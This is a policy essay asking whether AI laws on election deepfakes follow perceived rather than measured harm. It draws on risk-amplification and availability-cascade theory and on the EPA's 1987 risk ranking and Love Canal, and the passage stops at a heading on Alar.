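# When perceived AI harms rather than measured harms drive regulation

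## The claim being tested and the terms it needs

A recurring criticism of law on artificial intelligence (AI) is that legislators respond to the most widely circulated warnings about future harm and pay much less attention to harms that have been measured. The criticism matters because legislators have limited time and regulators have limited money. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that focusing on AI may distract from older threats to elections, such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

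The main test case is the election deepfake. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which 3.7 billion people could vote, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk for the next two years, above extreme weather and war. A companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), added that AI was amplifying distorted information "that could destabilize societies". Sixteen US states passed laws against deceptive AI in election messages during 2024, bringing the total to 20, according to *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), a survey by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes most such laws. By August 2026, 29 states had such laws in effect,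 and courts had permanently blocked the laws of two more, California and Hawaii, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

Researchers who reviewed the 2024 elections found far less effect from AI-made falsehoods than forecasts had suggested. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that such falsehoods had meaningfully affected results anywhere that year. Simon and Altay reached much the same view, as did the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. These findings raise the question of what legislators were responding to.

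### Three kinds of harm

Perceived harm is the harm that the public, the press or legislators believe a technology is doing or is about to do. Polls and expert surveys record it. The World Economic Forum's risk ranking is one example, although people have often quoted it as if it measured the risks themselves. According to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks*, the Forum asked 1,490 experts from business, government, universities and civil society how severe they thought various risks would be. The survey took place in September 2023, before any of the 2024 elections.

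Perceived harm can greatly exceed measured harm. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* found that Google News had indexed nearly 30,000 articles in a year on how AI tools might affect coming elections. Over roughly the same period, AI-related terms appeared in little more than 1 percent of over 300,000 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts on the social network X. The true share is probably higher, according to the article, but even five times that share would leave AI as a minor part of what users were correcting.

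Measured harm is harm that someone has counted or estimated by a stated method, such as a tally of cases, a loss figure or an experiment. It can be larger than the perceived kind as well as smaller. Take the cheap fake, which is misleading media that people make without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. The News Literacy Project, a US organisation that logged known falsehoods about the 2024 election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content, while the headlines that Kapoor and Narayanan collected were about AI. (A count of fakes is still only a step towards a count of harm, since a fake that nobody believes does little.)

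An absence of recorded effects can mean either that researchers looked with a method able to detect an effect and found none, or that they had no such method. CREST's *Estimating the Effects on the UK of State Information, Influence and Interference* reports that no agreed framework exists for measuring what foreign influence operations do to a country. Stockwell's phrase "no conclusive evidence" is compatible with either case, so it does not show that the effect was zero.

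Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so it can be large even when no harm has yet been measured. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-timed deepfake has a one in 200 chance of reversing a close race. Someone who studied 50 such races would have a 78 percent chance of finding no reversals (0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times), and might reasonably report that deepfakes had not changed a result. Yet across 1,000 such races, we would expect deepfakes to reverse five. The dispute is over whether the true probability is one in 200 or one in two million.

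### The parts of election harm

People who disagree about election deepfakes are often disagreeing about different quantities. It helps to write the harm out, in votes for simplicity:

*added harm = (number of fakes × people reached by each × effect per person) − harm that cheap fakes would have done anyway*

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 fakes each reach 100,000 voters and that one in 10,000 of those voters changes their vote. The fakes then move 200 votes. If the same people would have moved 150 votes with cheap fakes made without AI, AI has added 50. A restriction aimed only at AI could prevent at most those 50, even if everybody obeyed it. The formula is crude because audiences overlap and some fakes do far better than others, but each term has its own evidence.

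The *number of fakes* is how many deceptive items people put into circulation, which is smaller than the number of political items that involve AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. One of the 39 was a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to greet voters. The same caution applies to the much larger figures for the 2026 US midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) lists at least 164 AI-assisted political ads identified by early September and describes this as an undercount, but it includes any ad that campaigns generated or enhanced with AI tools, so an ad with a synthetic background would qualify.

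*People reached* is the audience for each fake. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as the bottleneck, because AI makes it cheaper to produce a false video but not to get people to watch it. The argument was strong in 2024, but it is weaker where campaigns buy their audience. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the 2024 sum (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

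The *effect per person* is how far an average viewer's vote, turnout or trust shifts. For ordinary political persuasion, Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Because the terms are multiplied together, an effect close to zero keeps the product small even when the number of fakes grows enormously. Averages from national contests may not apply to every race, though. Stockwell points out that voters may be more open-minded about candidates in local elections, which fewer fact-checkers watch.

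Of the terms, public debate most often leaves out the subtracted one, *what cheap fakes would have done anyway*. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by Rahul Gandhi, which made him appear to predict his opponent's victory. Neither edit needed AI. For each of the 39 deceptive cases in the WIRED collection, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and arrived at no more than a few hundred dollars. This is good evidence that the fakers could have managed without AI, but it doesn't show that they would have, since a few hundred dollars may well deter a bored teenager, though not a campaign. For the midterm ads the subtraction is probably large, since a campaign with millions to spend on an AI-made attack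 ad could have spent them on a conventional one.

Some harms fall outside the formula. One is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which requires no deepfake. In Argentina in 2023, the presidential candidate Patricia Bullrich responded to a scandalous recording of her choice for economy minister by suggesting that AI had made it, and nobody has established whether it had. Stockwell describes a British candidate who received abuse because people online, seeing that his profile picture looked edited, wrongly accused him of being an AI invention. Fear of AI fakes seems to have caused the harm in that case. Sexual deepfakes of women in politics also fall outside the formula, because they injure the person shown regardless of what viewers do at the polls.

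### How the hypothesis could fail

The hypothesis is that legislators restrict AI more when perceived harm is greater, and that measured harm explains little beyond that. It may be true for election deepfakes but not for other harms, so it needs predictions that can be tested separately for each harm.

If legislators follow perception, new laws should cluster after bursts of public attention, regardless of how many fakes are counted. Sixteen new state laws in the election year with the most advance coverage on record are weak evidence for this, because the tools improved during the same months in which the coverage grew. A legislator who watched only the technology might have acted at about the same time. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* also records state deepfake bills from 2019 onward, well before the present alarm.

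Legislators' actions after reassuring evidence arrived are more telling. If perceived harms drive regulation, they should have carried on regardless, and in 2025 they did. Lawmakers in 25 states took up election deepfake bills that year, despite what R Street calls "little evidence" of the feared impact, and in the five states where bills had advanced furthest, 83 percent of the votes cast were in favour. By July 2026, MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states that had enacted such laws, including those that courts had blocked. The 2025 session is the most informative because the postmortems (post-election studies of how AI was used and with what effect) were recent and the next campaign had hardly begun. A legislator who voted for a restriction in the summer of 2026 could point to a surge in AI advertising that had not yet happened when those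 studies appeared. However, some of the 2025 votes may only reflect slow legislatures finishing what they had started.

The perception account also predicts that legislators should pass over harms that are well documented but get little coverage. Testing this requires harms with many recorded victims and few news stories. Sexual deepfakes are not a good test because they have identifiable victims and also make headlines. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted in 2025 up to 10 July, 42 dealt with sexually explicit material and only eight with political communications, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). That emphasis could reflect either the injuries or the news coverage.

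If legislators instead follow the evidence, they should have passed fewer new election laws after the 2024 postmortems or narrowed the existing ones. They should base bills on counts, losses or experiments, and they should pass laws on large but undramatic harms without waiting for a scandal. Clear evidence of this pattern across several harms would refute the hypothesis. If the pattern appeared for only some harms, the hypothesis would apply only to the others.

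### Law that runs ahead of measurement on purpose

Legislators may also have been responding to expected harm, in which case they were right to act before anyone had measured any. Supporters of the state laws make this argument. In its *Tracker*, the advocacy group Public Citizen describes a fake that appears days or hours before polling, too late for anyone to debunk it. Something similar had already happened in Slovakia in September 2023. Two days before the parliamentary vote, an audio clip spread in which the leader of a pro-NATO party seemed to discuss rigging the election, and the country's 48-hour ban on campaign coverage made the clip harder to correct. It remains unclear whether it changed many votes. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024 but warn against mistaking that for stability.

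An appeal to expected harm can excuse almost any law if nobody has to say how likely the harm is. The appeal becomes testable when its defenders give a probability, even a rough one, and lower it as more elections pass without the harm occurring. The design of the laws offers another check. A legislature worried about last-minute fakes would focus its restrictions on the period just before an election, and in more than half of the 28 states that had political deepfake laws by January 2026, the law applied only within a set number of days before an election. That fits the expected-harm account fairly well. It also fits a simpler explanation, that legislators chose narrow limits on political speech because they know courts are more likely to accept them than broad ones. Maryland's ban applies all year, so fear of last-minute fakes explains it less well, although legislators there may have had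 other dangers in mind.

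## How warnings about a risk grow into demands for law

Legislators, like everyone else, learn about most new risks second-hand. A state senator who votes on a deepfake bill has probably read about deepfakes and heard from constituents or lobbyists who have read about them too. Each person who passes on a warning can make the risk seem larger or smaller. The social amplification of risk and the availability cascade, two theories that long predate the current alarm about AI, describe how this happens. They overlap, but the first mainly describes the path a warning takes, while the second explains why people join in spreading it.

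### From an event to its ripples

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues wanted to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and heavy economic losses. Social amplification is the process by which media, institutions and social groups make a hazard seem larger than technical estimates indicate. The metaphor comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, strengthens some parts, drops others and sends on the result.

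The process starts with a *risk event*, such as an accident, a report of exposure or the discovery of old pollution. It can occur before anyone is harmed. The event sends a *signal*, a message about what may follow, which Kasperson and colleagues divide into facts, inferences from the facts, value judgments and symbols. In the case of the faked Slovak audio clip of 2023, the fact is that the clip circulated. The inference is that such clips can swing elections, the value judgment is that no democracy should tolerate them, and the symbol is the word "deepfake", with its connotations. A reporter can convey the last three with full force without knowing what effect the clip had.

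The signal then passes through *stations*, which include scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. People at each station select part of what they hear, interpret it through their values and check it against their peers' views. They can alter the message both when they hear it and when they retell it.

Scientists can be the first to filter information about a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. Its officials knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical, but they concentrated on food and groundwater because the country was anxious about those. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from air.

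Heavy coverage of a risk can raise concern even if it is balanced, because reassurance may not cancel out alarm. Dramatic information also raises concern. So does open disagreement among experts, which can persuade people that nobody understands the hazard, and experts on AI often disagree in public.

People's responses to a risk then have their own consequences, called *ripple effects*. After bacteria turned up in Swiss Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of it. French rivals were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, regardless of producer, fell by more than 25 percent. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it led to stricter regulation, stronger opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Some of the response may have added danger, because operators shut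 down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

Law is one of these ripples and can set off others, because people may take a new ban as further evidence of danger. The reverse process, *attenuation*, occurs when a hazard gets less attention than technical estimates would warrant. The 1988 examples were indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. Some attenuation is necessary, because people cannot attend to every hazard.

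### Dread and unfamiliarity

A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor may alarm a whole country. According to Kasperson and colleagues, this is because people think they understand trains but take the reactor accident as a sign that the operators are not in control and that worse may follow.

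Paul Slovic, a psychologist who helped develop the framework, had already asked people to rate hazards. His 1987 article in *Science*, *Perception of Risk*, reported that lay people's ratings depended heavily on dread and unfamiliarity, and less on death rates. Dread covers catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and a lack of personal control. Unfamiliar hazards are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed expected deaths much more closely, put it 20th and motor vehicles first. The more a hazard inspired dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated.

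This doesn't mean the public was simply wrong. People may reasonably object more to a risk that somebody else imposes than to one they choose, and multiplying probability by the number of deaths leaves that objection out. Kasperson and colleagues accept that some patterns in perception are errors and others reflect legitimate concerns.

In elections, the theory fairly clearly predicts that people will worry more about a deepfake than about a cheap fake that does the same damage, because deepfakes are new and cheap fakes are familiar. The gap between the News Literacy Project's count of fakes and the headlines of 2024 fits this prediction, but it also fits the view that reporters were sensibly watching the technology that was improving fastest.

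Retelling can add to the effect. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew as they retold it.

### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines this heuristic with social pressure. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, the repetition makes the claim easier to recall and so more plausible, and more people then repeat it. The paper's main cases are American and include the scares over toxic waste at Love Canal and over Alar, a chemical used on apples.

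In the *informational* half of the cascade, people who know little about a subject learn from what others appear to believe. Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr would have doubted this, but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have called the idea silly, but believes it because two others do. By the time Entin hears of it, all his friends agree, so he does too. Five people now hold the belief, and all of them rely on what Ames said. Relying on others is usually sensible when it is hard to find out for oneself, but the resulting consensus rests on so little information that a small shock can overturn it.

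In the *reputational* half, people adjust what they say to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. An official who considers a chemical spill harmless may express concern anyway, in case the public later decides otherwise and remembers who was "weak on the environment". Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance. Legislators have a similar reason to support a deepfake ban, since they may have to explain at length why they voted against it but not why they voted for it. Kuran and Sunstein also cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people had to match the length of a line after hearing the experimenter's confederates unanimously give a wrong answer. A third of the subjects gave a wrong answer too. When one confederate disagreed with the others, the rate dropped below one percent.

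In the 2025 legislative sessions, legislators kept voting for deepfake bills by wide margins, despite reassuring postmortems of the 2024 elections. If they had supported such laws only because everyone else seemed to believe in the danger, the postmortems should have weakened their support. Reputational pressure explains the votes better, and so does a sincere belief that the harm was still to come. It is also possible that most legislators never read a postmortem. We cannot tell from the votes alone which explanation is correct.

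As a claim spreads, people who doubt it first keep quiet, and later no doubters are left. Kuran and Sunstein call this an "unavailability cascade". The process did not get far with election deepfakes. Academic researchers published sceptical findings within months of the 2024 vote, and the R Street Institute openly opposed most of the state laws, so legislators who wanted a respectable reason to vote no could have found one.

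Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them *availability entrepreneurs* and say they work in campaign groups, companies, government and the media. They often believe what they say. Suicide-prevention hotlines, for instance, help to sustain the belief that suicides surge over the winter holidays, which is a good season for fundraising. The US suicide rate is not unusually high between Thanksgiving and New Year, but the hotlines exist to save lives, and the extra donations may well do so.

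Such campaigns often lead to laws through the same steps. A group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies. Journalists report the testimony, citizens write letters and call talk shows, and legislators pass a law that gives the group new opportunities to raise the subject.

Companies can exploit this process too. Kuran and Sunstein mention businesses that publicise a few enormous damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. The theory is nevertheless especially popular with opponents of regulation. In his essay *Availability Cascades*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. The essay opens with a quotation from H. L. Mencken about politicians who invent hobgoblins. Warnings that a law will destroy an industry could spread through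 the same process.

A cascade can also draw attention away from a real danger. In 1996 US drivers had about 500,000 collisions with deer, which killed 100 people, but the press seldom covered them, while it wrote constantly about industrial waste dumps. Some cascades do good, because a campaigner may be the only person able to rouse an indifferent public. Non-smokers who would look petulant complaining alone about smoke can change the rules when a thousand of them complain together. Evidence that a belief spread by cascade therefore shows how people came to hold it, but not whether it is true.

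### A hundred people and one changed mind

Small differences at the start of a cascade can decide how far it goes. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before that person will, the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose 100 people want their legislature to ban election deepfakes, but each will say so in public only after a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else to speak first, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person speaks, so the second does too. Two people have now spoken, so the third joins them, and eventually all 100 are calling for a ban.

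If the person who needed one companion becomes slightly more cautious and needs two, the campaign stops after the first person speaks, because nobody has a threshold of 1. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a pollster would find the two groups practically identical, but the legislature would hear from 100 people in the original group and only one in the changed group.

Where the change falls also matters. If the person with a threshold of 50 needs 51 instead, 50 people speak and the rest stay silent. An outsider can also restart the group that stalled at one voice, without changing anyone's opinion or producing new evidence. If an advocacy organisation sends a spokesperson, that makes a second voice. The two people with a threshold of 2 then join, which makes four voices. Those with thresholds of 3 and 4 follow, and so on until everyone has spoken.

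Unlike the people in the example, real people do not see everyone else's choices, and they give more weight to a governor than to a neighbour. Still, the example shows why the size of an outcry is a poor measure of how worried people are on average, and a worse measure of how much harm has occurred. A serious danger can also fail to cause an outcry because no second person speaks up.

### Tests on news about AI

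Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, applied the amplification framework to South Korea, where most people read the news through internet portals. They collected 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI from Naver, the largest portal, published there between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected the comments with the most net likes under each article, up to ten per article and 68,393 in all. They then used software to group the text into topics by similarity of meaning.

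The largest topics in the articles were about business, such as share prices, robots, the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix, and companies adopting AI. Readers who commented also wrote about shares and phones, and complained about short selling, game regulation and cryptocurrency losses. This suggests the press was not preoccupied with danger, although a search for "generative AI" will naturally catch a lot of corporate news.

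To measure risk more directly, Kim and Jung took 22 AI risks from earlier research and scored how closely the wording of the topics matched each risk's definition. A higher score means a closer match. The table gives each risk's rank, with its score in brackets, beside its rank in the Korean government's guidelines. A dash marks a risk outside the top five.

| Risk | Rank in news articles | Rank in readers' comments | Rank in government guidelines |
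|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1 (0.576) | – | – |
| Misuse | 2 (0.558) | 1 (0.507) | – |
| Industry disruption | 3 (0.518) | 2 (0.506) | – |
| Governance | 4 (0.510) | 3 (0.492) | – |
| Hallucination (false output) | 5 (0.508) | – | 2 |
| Labour market | – | 4 (0.483) | – |
| Leakage of sensitive information | – | 5 (0.482) | 1 |
| Privacy | – | – | 3 |
| Intellectual property | – | – | 4 |
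| Bias | – | – | 5 |

They concluded that the press had only a limited influence on what readers worried about. That may be right, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. They treated a score as meaningful only if it was at least 0.5, and just two of the comment scores reach that, one of them by 0.006. The scores also measure shared vocabulary, so an article that reassured readers about cybersecurity could score as high as one that frightened them. And because readers were commenting on particular articles, their comments are weak evidence of what they worried about the rest of the time.

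The AI harms that the press covers differ by country and by politics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out 12,385 that reported a negative impact of AI and to sort the impacts into seven categories. An article could fall into several categories. On a hand-labelled sample, the model's sorting scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure.

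The category that includes disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation accounted for the most articles in Australia, Britain, India and Israel, and the second most in South Africa and the United States. Its share was lowest in the United States, at 31.1 percent, compared with 38.6 percent in Australia, even though many US states had already restricted election deepfakes. This fits poorly with a simple theory that more coverage produces more law, but a share measures emphasis rather than volume. The sample held 7,893 US articles, so about 2,450 fell in this category, more than half as many as all the articles from the other five countries combined.

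In the United States, outlets on the right mentioned malicious use in 43.1 percent of their articles and those on the left in 36.2 percent. Outlets on the right often meant governments using AI to suppress conservative opinion, while those on the left often meant AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Misinformation, counted separately, had almost equal shares, 20.8 percent on the right and 21.6 percent on the left, and both sides published warnings about elections. A worry shared by outlets on both sides is easier to turn into a bill that both parties will support, though the study did not follow any bills.

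*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) extended the method to 27 countries and 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles. Existential risks, such as loss of human control over AI, appeared in 7.24 percent, and environmental risks in 1.86 percent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and environmental harm less often (0.7 against 2.4 percent). The model sorted articles less accurately in this study, with a score of 0.60, and the researchers kept only the six categories it recognised reasonably well. Both studies also left out most of the articles they identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so they describe the free English-language press best.

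Neither study compares coverage with harm. A risk that appears in 7 percent of articles might deserve 1 percent or 30. The studies measure what the press emphasised, but showing that it exaggerated would also require measuring the harm.

The same caution applies to longer records, although they do help compare AI with other risks. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) analysed 271,854 US news articles about risk from January 2000 to July 2021. Earlier researchers had usually searched for one hazard at a time, which makes any hazard look important. Bryce and colleagues instead searched for general words such as "threat" and "hazard" and used software to identify the topics. Technology made up only 6 percent of the total. They also found 14 *signal events*, defined as stories that produced at least two days of abnormally heavy coverage within 30 days,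 with 15 or more articles on each of those days. The only one in technology was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Data breaches at Target, Yahoo! and Equifax did not qualify, though they affected many millions of people.

Covid-19 accounted for several of the 14 and also changed the coverage of other topics. Risk news grew by 72 percent overall, while the opioid crisis and women's health received less attention. This gives some support to Simon and Altay's worry about distraction, since one large story evidently can crowd out others. Covid-19 was an exceptionally large story, though, and the data end more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Heavy coverage is also not necessarily exaggerated, since Covid-19 had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans by the end of the series.

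*Where Risk Travels* (Yao and Xi, 2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to produce false statements. Users who noticed more hallucination also tended to perceive more media hype. Perceived hype was associated with a greater sense of risk and a stronger intention to share information, but not with more fact-checking. This is the pattern a cascade would produce, with people passing on a warning without verifying it. The survey shows only that these attitudes occur together, though, and people who already feel at risk may be quicker to notice hype.

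### Can the framework be wrong?

The most serious objection to the amplification framework is that it can explain opposite public reactions after the fact without predicting either. It attributes an outcry over a minor hazard to someone amplifying the risk along the way, and the lack of one over a serious hazard to someone attenuating it. The framework's own users concede part of this objection. Kim and Jung note that it has no tools for measuring how much amplification has occurred, and Bryce and colleagues cite several researchers who complain that there are no clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has occurred at all.

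A second objection is that people do not passively absorb what experts and reporters tell them. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Petts, Horlick-Jones and Murdock, 2001), published by the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, analysed British newspaper and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999 and examined how lay people interpreted it. People combined what they were told with personal experience and local knowledge, and they used the media with some sophistication. Journalists responded to the public's concerns as well as shaping them. HSE's published summary, *Social amplification of risk* (2001), concludes that the social amplification framework is useful for raising questions but does not give a coherent account of how the media affect people.

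Defenders have a good answer to the criticism that the theory treats audiences as passive. In the 1988 article, every recipient of a message is a station that may weaken or strengthen it, and Bryce and colleagues repeat that amplification is not a passive transfer of facts to an audience. The criticism may have lasted because the word "amplification" suggests a loudspeaker and a crowd.

Kasperson and colleagues were more modest about prediction. They offered a "fledgling conceptual framework" and said that only time would show whether a theory built on it could predict public responses. They also denied that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, because in their view the public's response helps determine the risk. This protects the framework from the charge that it treats the public as ignorant, but it also makes the framework harder to test, because nobody can tell whether people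 have amplified a risk without an independent estimate of the harm. In practice, the 1988 article relies on such estimates throughout, beginning with its opening question about risks that experts consider minor.

Researchers can make the idea testable by narrowing it. A companion project for the UK regulator, HSE's *The impact of social amplification of risk on risk communication* (2001), sought hypotheses about what triggers amplification, and HSE (2002) reported that researchers may need to study the process topic by topic because general rules do not hold. Bryce and colleagues went further by using a numerical rule for signal events, which a story can fail to meet. For AI law, researchers could similarly choose in advance a measure of attention, a measure of harm and a date by which they expect legislation, and then compare several harms. Election deepfakes suit this test better than most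 harms because researchers have counted both the headlines and the fakes.

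## What earlier risk scares did to regulation

Long before anyone said it of AI law, critics said that pollution law followed fear, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated the charge itself. In 1986 the agency's head, Lee Thomas, asked staff to compare the dangers posed by all the problems it might tackle. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), is the closest precedent for asking whether law follows perceived harm, because the staff could compare their own ranking of the dangers with the public's and with what the agency was actually doing.

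### The EPA ranks its own problems

About 75 career managers and experts worked on the project for about nine months. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the EPA's policy analysis office, describes the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*. The staff listed 31 environmental problems and formed four groups to rank them by risk of cancer, other illness, ecological damage and "welfare" losses such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They never combined the four rankings because they had no agreed way to weigh dying fish against a case of cancer. The groups judged the risk that remained under existing controls, and ignored the cost of reducing it, whether people took it by choice and the benefits that came with it.

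EPA staff then looked at national polls taken by the Roper Organization between 1984 and 1986. The table combines the expert and public rankings in EPA Journal (1987), the agency's magazine, with Morgenstern's account of where the agency put its effort.

| Problem | EPA experts' ranking | Public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | 1 | High |
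| Pesticide residues on food | High | 7 | Low |
| Indoor air pollution other than radon | High for health | 10 | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 | Low |
| Radon in homes | High for health | 14 (as "non-nuclear radiation") | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | 15 | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". The match was loose, though. Accidents at chemical plants ranked third in the polls, but Morgenstern lists accidental releases of toxic chemicals among the problems the agency did little about.

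The expert ranking was not a direct measure of harm either, because much of the data the participants had hoped to rely on did not exist. They had reasonably good figures for about 30 hazardous air pollutants, out of hundreds or even thousands of candidates, and had to guess whether those 30 were the worst or only the ones somebody had studied. A low ranking could also mean that regulation was working, as with industrial water pollution. But the remaining risk from hazardous waste looked low even though the government had made no large effort to control it in the past.

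Frederick Allen, who served on the task force, pointed out in the magazine that the experts had judged harm to the whole country, while most people think about what might happen to them. Even so, the public's worry about waste does not seem to have come from personal experience. In the polls, 76 percent of respondents called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 percent thought any toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health.

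Global warming complicates the lesson. The experts ranked it high because of the harm it might do to the whole world, at a time when hardly anyone could point to damage already done. If they had counted only measured harm, their ranking would have been worse and closer to the public's.

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, had the EPA's Science Advisory Board review the work. The board's committees had 39 members, mostly from outside the agency. Their report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), described the EPA as "reactive" because it carried out laws that Congress passed in response to public concerns, with whatever money Congress allotted. The committees found "little correlation" between the resources the agency devoted to a problem and the risk the problem posed. The first of the report's ten recommendations was to direct effort to wherever it could reduce risk the most. This filled a gap in the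 1987 study, since a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a moderate one with a cheap remedy.

The committee also wanted the EPA to budget according to risk where the law gave it discretion, but the law gave it little. The agency administered nine major statutes, many with deadlines, and according to Morgenstern nobody accepted "we were working on something more important" as a reason for missing one. Once Congress had turned a worry into a statutory duty, officials had to spend time on it even if they privately thought it minor.

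### Love Canal and Superfund

Morgenstern lists Superfund, the federal scheme for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste, as a high-effort programme addressing a relatively low risk. It grew out of events in a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical company dumped about 21,800 tons of chemicals in a disused canal trench between 1942 and 1953. Builders later put houses and an elementary school beside it. Heavy rain in 1976 and 1977 raised the water table, waste came to the surface, and investigators found chemical vapours in nearby basements.

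On 2 August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency at Love Canal and ordered pregnant women and children under two to leave. Five days later President Carter declared a federal emergency, which paid to move 239 families from the two nearest rings of houses. Lois Gibbs, a resident who believed the chemicals had made her children ill, founded a homeowners' association. Several hundred families joined it within 48 hours, according to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022). Kuran and Sunstein treat the campaign as a leading example of an availability cascade.

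The evidence available at the time was thin. An EPA official who visited recalled that the father of a child with a birth defect objected to a press report of "only five cases", saying that five was terrifying in so small a community. The rate does matter more than the count, but in a small community a few chance cases can double the rate. In May 1980 the EPA released a study reporting damaged chromosomes in residents. The study had no control group, it relied on volunteers, and the laboratory staff knew whose samples they were examining. A better-designed study later found no excess chromosome damage. But within days of the first study, Carter declared another emergency so that about 700 more families could leave, which EPA (1980) justified by the "cumulative evidence of exposure". Congress had already held long hearings on toxic dumps, and in September the House passed its bill by 351 votes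 to 23. Carter signed the Superfund law that December, 28 months after the first emergency.

Proper measurement came much later, paid for in part by a federal agency created through the Superfund legislation (Clapp 2009, *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*). Researchers traced 6,181 former residents through 1996. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008, *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*) found 725 deaths, 1.04 times the number expected from rates in New York State outside New York City, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009, *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*) found slightly fewer cancers than expected, at 0.95 times the state rate. Bladder and kidney cancers were each more than 40 percent above expectation, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the excess.

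Deaths from injuries, including suicides and road accidents, were 41 percent higher than expected, and almost double among women. The researchers could not tell whether chemicals or the stress of living through the affair had contributed. Accounts of birth defects conflict. Scott (2008) reported that the state health department's preliminary findings showed higher rates among former residents, whereas *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, said the state had found nothing unusual. The department's own findings deserve more weight than a magazine's summary of them.

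These studies do not prove that the evacuation was an overreaction, though sceptics often cite them as proof. Most residents had moved away by the time the follow-up began, so the studies cannot show what another 20 years beside the landfill would have done to them. However, Congress did create a national programme when nobody had reliably measured the harm at the site that prompted it, and the later measurements were much less alarming than the coverage had been.

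### Alar

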